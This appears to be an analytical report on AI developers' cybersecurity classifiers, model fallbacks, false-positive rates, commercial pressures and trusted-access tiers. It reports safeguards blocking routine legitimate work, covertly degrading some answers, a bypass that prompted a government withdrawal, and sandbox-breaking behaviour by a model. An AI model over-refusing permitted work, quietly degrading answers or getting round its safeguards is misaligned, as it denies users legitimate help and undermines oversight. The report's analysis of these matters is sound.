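The classifiers are more likely to intervene, and they work in two stages. A small system called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. The second model checks only the traffic that the probe flags, which presumably saves computing power. It can clear a request that was flagged by mistake, but it can't block one that the probe missed.

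Anthropic trained the second model on examples of forbidden security exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks, because these make large-scale misuse possible. Programmers also use coding agents for long tasks, so the classifiers have to distinguish their work from misuse.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The test script could therefore trigger a block even if the programmer never mentioned passwords. The classifiers also check what the model writes, so they can stop an answer partway through.

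If the safeguards block a request, Claude Code runs it again on Opus 4.8, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the programmer switches back. Switching back may not help, because whatever triggered the block may still be in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

If programmers turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Companies that use Anthropic's programming interface have no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, the model stops and gives a reason, which could halt an unattended agent.

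Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 but still sends blocked security requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is much better at exploitation, so sending security requests there would give blocked users more of the ability that Anthropic wants to withhold. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on security tasks, because the classifiers intervened in every security test it ran. Opus 4.8 is still a capable assistant. CyberScoop described its security help as impressive, though not unique, when Fable 5 came out.

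Anthropic also reviews usage afterwards. When it launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, to look for attacks spread over many requests and harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked. It said it would not train new models on this data. Since September, eligible businesses have been able to use Fable without this storage, while Anthropic prepares a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud.

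### How OpenAI rerouted requests

OpenAI's fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 worked similarly. OpenAI warned that it could also affect developers whose work only resembled security work, and asked them to report mistakes.

OpenAI at first ran its checks on whole accounts, which was the biggest difference from Anthropic's system. A programmer with a flagged account could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme, which required individuals to verify their identity. Anthropic's fallback applies to one conversation, so a programmer can open a new one and keep using Fable.

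Checking whole accounts lets a developer see patterns across requests, which may catch a user who divides an attack into innocent-looking steps. But each mistake harms an honest user much more than a mistake about a single request would. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

OpenAI was also slower to tell users when their requests had been rerouted. When it published this guidance, only a test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, though OpenAI expected to add notices to its other products within days. Until then, a programmer could easily have mistaken the weaker model's answers for poor answers from the stronger one.

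OpenAI gave no measured rate for these interruptions. It said only that it expected them to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

A classifier usually scores each request on how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold widens the safety margin, so the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model.

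Anthropic said it accepted the drawbacks for users so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. A wide safety margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers will probably get answers only to requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution, which are unlikely to do harm.

The argument is reasonable if the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from the public, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic could also have waited until it had more accurate classifiers. At launch it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and admitted they were stricter than ideal. Some of the early false positives therefore occurred because Anthropic released the model early.

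A wider margin can block many harmless requests. In an invented example with the same proportions as the one about attackers and honest users, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of these and 1% of the rest. That is 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven blocks are mistakes.

Suppose the developer widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones. It then stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 4,440 for each extra harmful request stopped. A developer might accept that if a single missed request could give an attacker a working exploit for widely used software. It would be hard to justify if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

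Coding agents run into these errors more often, because the classifiers check every call an agent makes to the model. If they wrongly flag 0.1% of calls, a job of 200 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999^200). If they wrongly flag 1%, the chance is about 87%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. A project with many security-related files may trigger the classifiers repeatedly, while another never does. For the same error rate per call, this clustering means fewer jobs have any errors, but those that do may have several.

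### What Anthropic and outside testers measured

The published rates for Fable 5 range from under 5% to 100% because they count different things and cover different subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, collects several results from independent testers. One tester, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, runs an index of ten tests of economically useful work. Another group used Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks.

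| Who measured it | What they counted | Share that triggered safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Fable 5 sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 tasks in its index | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Fable 5 biology and security questions | Nearly 100% |
| Anthropic, July | Fable 5 calls on FrontierBench | 42% |
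| Anthropic, July | Opus 5 calls on FrontierBench | 5% |

Anthropic's figure of under 5% comes from early data on real use. A session counts once, whether the classifiers blocked one call or all of them. The figure covers all users and every topic that leads to a fallback, including biology, and some of those blocks were presumably correct. It therefore isn't a false positive rate, and it doesn't measure the share of programmers affected. If programmers were typical users, someone who started 20 sessions a week would see a fallback in fewer than one of them, on average. The number may be higher, because programmers deal with security more often than most people.

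The figure also predates a classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Artificial Analysis's results are more relevant to scientists than to programmers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that its fallback rate was eight to nine percent of tasks, mostly scientific ones. The classifiers also often flagged science questions on Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI's rate of nearly 100% covers only biology and security questions. But a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, perhaps because that test starts from a compiled program.

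The FrontierBench rates come from Anthropic's own system card for Opus 5. Anthropic ran the test's 74 tasks five times on each model. The classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls, on 26% of its attempts, and 5% of Opus 5's calls, on 4% of its attempts. (The wording for Fable 5 could also mean 42% of the calls within the affected attempts.)

On either reading, the errors were clustered. If the classifiers had flagged calls at random at a similar rate, almost every long attempt would have contained at least one flag, but 74% of Fable 5's attempts contained none. The errors probably cluster because whatever triggers the classifiers usually stays in the conversation and triggers them again.

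FrontierBench isn't a representative sample of programming. Its tasks include computational biology, physics simulation and speeding up programs on graphics chips, so the biology filters probably caused some of the flags. The 42% shows how badly the launch-era filters could disrupt difficult technical work, but most programmers would have seen far fewer blocks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a safety classifier on the same test. Sol refuses most hacking tasks, mainly because of its training, so Anthropic's count of classifier flags would not include those refusals. The result still suggests that a model can refuse most hacking tasks without its filters interrupting ordinary engineering.

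Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its security classifiers wrongly block requests more often than some of its other classifiers. When a request is blocked before the answer starts, Anthropic charges the customer if the block came from its classifiers for biology, AI development or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers), but not if it came from a security classifier. Anthropic says the three categories it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

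### How the filters affect test scores

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* provides the best public measure of how much the safeguards hinder programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Some of the five-point difference may be chance. But when the safeguards intervened in Fable 5.1's run, an Opus model finished the task, so a customer without a fallback would have seen a larger drop.

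Outside testers couldn't make this comparison for Fable 5 because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public. They had to decide whether to count a blocked task as a failure, let Opus 4.8 finish it, or leave it out. Letting Opus 4.8 finish shows what a customer would get, while leaving out blocked tasks gives a better idea of Fable 5's ability, but only on subjects the filters allow.

Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with the fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

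On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the diversion may not explain the whole difference. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5, an older competitor.

Testers sometimes had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so testers who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8. Anthropic also limited some requests without telling users. According to The Decoder, the company worsened Fable 5's answers on topics such as designing AI chips to hinder the development of competing models. Anthropic said this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's current help page lists such requests among those that lead to a visible fallback.

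The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days under its data policy.

The filters also complicate Anthropic's comparisons between its models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5 received a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, but when safeguards intervened for Fable 5.1, another model completed the task. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from this change, though Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

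*Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test without the filters would measure a product that the public can't buy. A test with them may soon be out of date, because Anthropic can change the filters at any time. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the test date, the number of blocked tasks, and scores with and without the fallback.

### Complaints from programmers and security researchers

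Many of the complaints about Fable 5 at launch came from scientists. The Decoder quotes a medical physicist who couldn't use the model because "I use the word nuclear a lot". Programmers had similar problems. One user reported that the filters flagged a basic security review as a cybersecurity risk. Such a review could count as low-risk dual use under the four categories Anthropic published the following month, so the block may have been part of the safety margin rather than an error.

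Security researchers found the filters even broader. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Anthropic now classes most such work as benign, so by its own standard the classifiers were wrong about most of it.

Lee described only his first tests, and Fable 5 later refused few of Kassianik and colleagues' log investigations. But on its current help page, Anthropic tells Fable users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine security tasks. Security professionals should probably not rely on the model for their daily work until they have been vetted.

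Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes these interruptions as a major complaint developers had about Anthropic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

These accounts show which kinds of work went wrong, but not how often, because people whose requests were blocked are much more likely to post than people whose work went smoothly.

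### Fewer blocks after July

Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks with each of its main releases since then. In July, it said it expected Opus 5's security classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The FrontierBench results are consistent with this. The classifiers interrupted 85% fewer attempts with Opus 5, although that count includes the other filters.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer security interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer requests overall, in early testing across three of Anthropic's products.

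If the two 60% reductions compound, Fable 5.2 blocks about 84% fewer security requests than Fable 5, which would bring it close to Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, because one reduction is in interventions per Claude Code session and the other is in blocks across several products. Anthropic hasn't said in these announcements how many sessions the original filters interrupted, so programmers can't work out how many interruptions remain.

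An AI developer can reduce blocks in three ways. It can narrow the safety margin, which lets more harmful requests through unless something else changes. It can train a more accurate classifier, which may block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Or it can decide to allow a task it previously blocked.

Anthropic did at least two of these with Fable 5.1. It made the classifiers more precise, and it allowed everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. The announcement's summary says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", but the details attribute the reduction to both changes. Not all the requests that the old rule stopped were blocked by mistake, so the classifiers' accuracy must have improved by less than the headline suggests.

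Some separate evidence suggests that Fable 5.1's classifiers are more accurate than Fable 5's. Anthropic took a sample of security-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many each product's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The result depends on the language model's judgement of what is defensive, but the sessions come from real work rather than invented prompts.

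### Did the classifiers miss more harmful requests?

Pogorelec reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The system cards give some evidence for the earlier models. Anthropic compiled examples of harmful requests from its prohibited and high-risk categories and measured the share that each product's classifiers flagged. Opus 5's classifiers flagged nearly as many as Fable 5's, and Fable 5.1's reached the top of the scale.

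This supports the claim that Anthropic removed many blocks without missing any more of the obvious attacks. But once a classifier gets the top score, the test can't show whether the next version is better or slightly worse on harder cases. Anthropic also wrote the rules, chose the examples and ran the test.

Anthropic deliberately made an exception for source code. Fable 5.1, a stronger model than Fable 5, is allowed to search any source code for the hard-to-find vulnerabilities that Fable 5 was not supposed to look for. This may help defenders more than attackers, but attackers can now get help that the earlier policy was meant to deny them, so the claim of equal protection can apply only to the tasks that Anthropic still blocks.

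## How does the business of selling coding tools bear on these limits?

A programmer whose coding agent halts because of a false positive is usually a paying customer. This gives AI developers a financial reason to block less, especially if they earn much of their money from programmers.

### How much of the income comes from coding

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

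Analysts credit programmers with much of this growth. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Patience (2026) says that Anthropic's run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, mainly because of business adoption and Claude Code. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) also link Anthropic's commercial lead to the success of Claude Code.

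The investment site inter.capital puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The February figure is roughly an eighth of Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which was equivalent to about $19 billion a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since then, so Claude Code's share may have changed a lot.

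An eighth is probably too low for coding as a whole, because other companies also build coding tools on Claude and pay Anthropic for each use. inter.capital cites surveys in which Claude does 42% to 54% of the coding work that businesses give to AI, and OpenAI's models do about 21%.

Anthropic charges for most work by the amount of text its models read and write. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, these usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. Coding agents can run up large bills because they read files, run tests and check their own work over many calls. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't code average under $75 a month. This suggests that many of the large bills come from programmers.

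OpenAI's dependence on Codex is harder to estimate. In July, Brookhart and colleagues mentioned reports that OpenAI had delayed its own share sale until 2027, so comparable accounts may not be published for some time. OpenAI also has a far larger consumer business, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week by August. Relative to its size, Anthropic probably has more to lose from annoying programmers.

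### What developers lose by blocking

The most expensive limit is keeping a model off the market. Anthropic charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as it later did for Fable 5, but sold it to very few customers. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the business research firm Forrester, puts the number of partner organisations at roughly 50 in April and 150 in June. Forrester argues that a company about to sell shares was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely.

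That is a reasonable guess about motive, but the release doesn't confirm it. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, so it might have released Fable 5 in June whether or not it was considering a share sale.

The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company was short of computing power and so had less to lose by turning some customers away. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to take the model out of its subscription plans after two weeks and put it back when it had the capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which Rijo says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts.

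Once a model is on sale, the main danger to its developer is that customers switch. Sacra says that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best at a task. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. This shows how quickly a business can switch, though safeguards had nothing to do with Spellbook's decision. The customers who complained about interrupted coding sessions could also switch.

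A few customers have a lot of bargaining power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

Still, there is little sign that customers left in large numbers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that existing customers spend about nine times as much as the same customers did a year earlier. This figure wouldn't show whether some sent their security work to a competitor while their total spending on Claude kept rising, as some may have done.

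Customers' reactions also give a developer one-sided evidence about where to set its filters, and relying on them alone would lead it to block too little. A programmer whose legitimate request is blocked notices at once and can complain or leave. But when a classifier misses an attack, the victim may be a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer and never learns which model the attacker used.

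Enforcing the rules also costs money. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking them. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue for the nine months. Hackers may account for very little of it, since Sacra says the estimate includes breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms. But it gives an idea of how much income a less careful developer could keep by not looking for violations.

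### The 30-day retention rule

Safeguards can put customers off without blocking anything. Anthropic's rule that it stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days is an example.

The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, which means the provider stores none of their traffic. It made little difference to ordinary subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time. Anthropic says the change applied to organisations that had zero data retention in its developer console, in Claude Code, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. According to Forrester, the rule overrode these organisations' existing agreements whenever they used the new models, and they couldn't opt out.

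Businesses choose zero retention to keep sensitive material away from outsiders, and a company that uses a coding agent may send most of its source code to the agent. Anthropic promised to log all employee access to the stored data and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises limit what can go wrong, but they don't help a business that has told its own clients that nobody else will store their data.

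Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) says that Microsoft, which resells Fable 5, told its own employees the day after the launch not to use it for work. Mentat is a minor site and a weak source for such a striking claim. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* quotes a critic who thought lack of control over data would decide whether businesses adopted public models, and who advised them to use purpose-built models instead. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the retention rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

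Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses had complained that the requirement made it hard to use the company's best models with sensitive information, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system meant to give customers the same privacy as zero retention while still letting Anthropic police misuse. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, judged that the new privacy terms and lower costs were a bigger win for customers than the improvements to the model.

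*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

It isn't clear how much the rule cost Anthropic in sales. The table uses Sacra's revenue figures. The figure for late 2025 is the year's total revenue minus revenue from the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Status of Fable 5 |
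|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | – | Not released |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | Not released |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | On sale for a few days in June |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | On sale; retention rule eased in September |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, the first in which businesses could use Fable 5 for more than a few days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Price cuts account for about $600 million of the $1.4 billion difference.

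*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests several other causes, including Fable's retention problem (which the filing discusses), users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and a claimed summer dip in demand. Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain much of the quarter. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each of the other causes contributed, and the company would probably struggle to tell as well.

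### Reasons to keep the limits

A developer can also lose money by blocking too little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in the filing about people using Claude to create malware, send phishing messages and attack infrastructure. The company also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

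Governments can stop sales altogether. In June, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer for almost three weeks, after officials learned of a way around its safeguards. The withdrawal stopped far more legitimate work than any classifier could. The risk of another such order gives a company a commercial reason to be strict, especially just before it sells shares. But managers could easily give too much weight to false positives, because these cost a little money every day, while a government order or a major attack may never come.

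Anthropic has sometimes kept a limit that cost it business. It refused to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the filing, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The dispute involves a different kind of limit, so it reveals little about where Anthropic would set a security filter, but it is evidence that the company doesn't always choose the most profitable policy.

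Anthropic's work before the launch of Fable 5 is more ambiguous. The company says it doubled the number of people working on the model's security safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, but it gives no headcount, so the size of the effort is unclear. Those people could have been improving other products, but their work also helped Anthropic sell a model it had considered too dangerous to release widely.

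Commercial pressure can make filters stricter at first, because accurate ones take longer to build. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and wrote of its biology filters that the priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

### Security as a product

Developers can also make money from the abilities they restrict. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the scans would run on Mythos 5, the version of the model with security classifiers off.

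Customers cannot give Mythos 5 instructions. An employee chooses code for the model to scan, and the model returns a list of flaws. For each flaw, the list gives its type, its severity, the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. The employee can then use Claude Code to fix the flaws, with whichever models the company normally has, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security firms to put Mythos 5 inside their products in a similar way.

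Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets an attacker try to steer the model towards something harmful. Someone who can get only a patch or an alert from it can do much less harm. This seems right for exploits, since customers can't request them. The argument is weaker for finding flaws, because the list of flaws is the product, and an attacker who obtained someone else's code could use the list too. Anthropic says customers should scan code they own. It also limits the service to Claude Enterprise customers, who are easier to identify than monthly subscribers.

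The arrangement lets Anthropic earn money from its strongest security model without lifting the limits on Fable. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary usage, with no extra fee, so customers with more code to scan pay more. OpenAI also has a business interest in serving defenders, since it offers its Cyber models to vetted security teams and uses free scans to introduce open-source projects to its tools.

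Neither company says in these announcements how much its security work earns, and some of that work costs money. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help to secure open-source software, after donating $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. But a successful security product would give a company less reason to offer everyone uncontrolled access to a skill, because it could charge for controlled access. The company would also gain from strict limits on its ordinary models, because defenders who were refused there would have a reason to buy the security product. Critics could then reasonably ask whether some limits are there to protect the public or to increase sales.

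### Better classifiers or commercial pressure?

Each main Anthropic release since July has had fewer security blocks, and both the company's critics and its defenders can cite these events to support their views. The September release combined fewer blocks with new privacy terms and a 75% cut in the charge for rereading material the model had already processed. Axios interpreted the package as an effort to retain customers, in a month when many people expected Anthropic to file for its share sale.

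The evidence of commercial pressure is strongest for the retention rule. Customers complained, a competitor offered better terms, and Anthropic exempted eligible businesses from the storage before the technology meant to replace it was ready, so better technology can't explain the concession. Anthropic may have decided it didn't need the stored data for carefully chosen customers, but in June it had called the data necessary.

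A more accurate classifier, with fewer false positives, would please customers and could be just as safe. Anthropic's own tests give some support to the claim that accuracy improved. Even if the company trained the better classifier only to keep customers from leaving, the public would be no worse off unless that motive led Anthropic to accept more missed attacks.

The decision to let Fable 5.1 search anyone's source code for vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Under its July rule for Fable 5, Anthropic could already unblock more searches whenever competitors' models improved. Those improvements also give customers alternatives. Anthropic then has both a safety reason and a sales reason to make the same change, and an outsider who sees only the change can't tell which reason led to it.

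Fable 5.1's permission goes further than the July rule. Anthropic can still defend it by arguing that maintainers gain more than attackers from searching source code, but it already believed that in July, when it kept the block. The differences by September were more accurate classifiers, stronger competing models, and three months of customer complaints.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake in the company will choose most of the directors. This structure permits Anthropic to give up sales for safety, but it doesn't determine how many false positives the company should accept.

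Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as saying that the company won't slow its AI development alone and wants most such measures to apply to the whole industry. A prospectus is a poor guide to how a company will behave, since its purpose is to sell shares. But the argument against acting alone also applies to security filters. If one developer blocks a task and its rivals don't, it loses customers, and attackers can use another model.

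## Who is given fewer restrictions, and on what terms?

In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both started trusted access programmes, which lift some blocks for vetted users. Anthropic gave its strongest model to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI offered individuals an automated identity check. By October both companies had adopted tiers of access, with tougher checks for more dangerous work.

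### From Project Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations had access. They could use the model for work that Anthropic now blocks for ordinary customers, such as penetration testing and searching binaries for flaws.

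On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

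Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release such a model widely. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later, perhaps because it had decided to accept strong safeguards that weren't yet precise.

The original Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. In October, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing and kept the name Cyber Verification Program. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic invites security professionals to apply for whichever of three tiers suits their work.

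According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. So far, more than 33,000 of these have a critical or high severity rating. The figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, an estimate outsiders can't check.

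Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission to support defenders of infrastructure and open-source software, and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

### What Anthropic checks and unlocks

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
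| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None set |

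Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as Anthropic's most capable model for security research. An independent researcher with a paid plan can therefore apply for a class of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. But Anthropic sets the safeguards by tier, so the researcher doesn't get the model's full range of help. Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real but not developing exploits. Maintainers who need a working exploit as proof may find it hard to predict which requests it covers.

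An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks an in-house team for evidence of its company's security programme, the name of its lead, and either professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability.

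In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The programme has no more direct check of permission, and a model can't check it from a prompt. Anthropic still relies on the applicant's word for each test, but it knows who the applicant is and can hold them accountable.

To get Specialized Access, an organisation has to show that it is allowed to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most people who protect a grid do defensive work.

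Approved members still face some limits. Anthropic bans outcomes such as extortion in every tier, leaves its biology filters on, and warns that members may still be blocked by mistake. It also stores members' data by default, so that people can review activity its automated checks flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt.

Members may use the programme only on their own organisation's code and systems, or for independent research such as bug bounty hunting. A firm that wants to work for clients needs separate approval for each service. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients never see the raw output.

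### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, while security teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited members from stealing data, creating malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse binaries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals joined the wider programme through an online identity check and companies through an OpenAI representative. Joining did not give automatic access to the new model, which went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also gave the model to AISI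 and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test its abilities and safeguards.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it published an example of how a user's access changes the response. If a user asks for an exploit that demonstrates a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. If the user is a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit. If the defender then asks it to try the exploit on a live system, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

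The request in OpenAI's example includes no evidence that the user is authorized to attack the live system. Whether the model helps therefore depends on checks OpenAI made before the conversation and on the user staying within the approved work.

In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general-purpose models, and the company recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers the specially trained Cyber models for confirming exploits and testing systems. According to the trade article *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, both tiers require an identity check, continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement. Since 1 September, users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

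### What the Critical rating required of Astra

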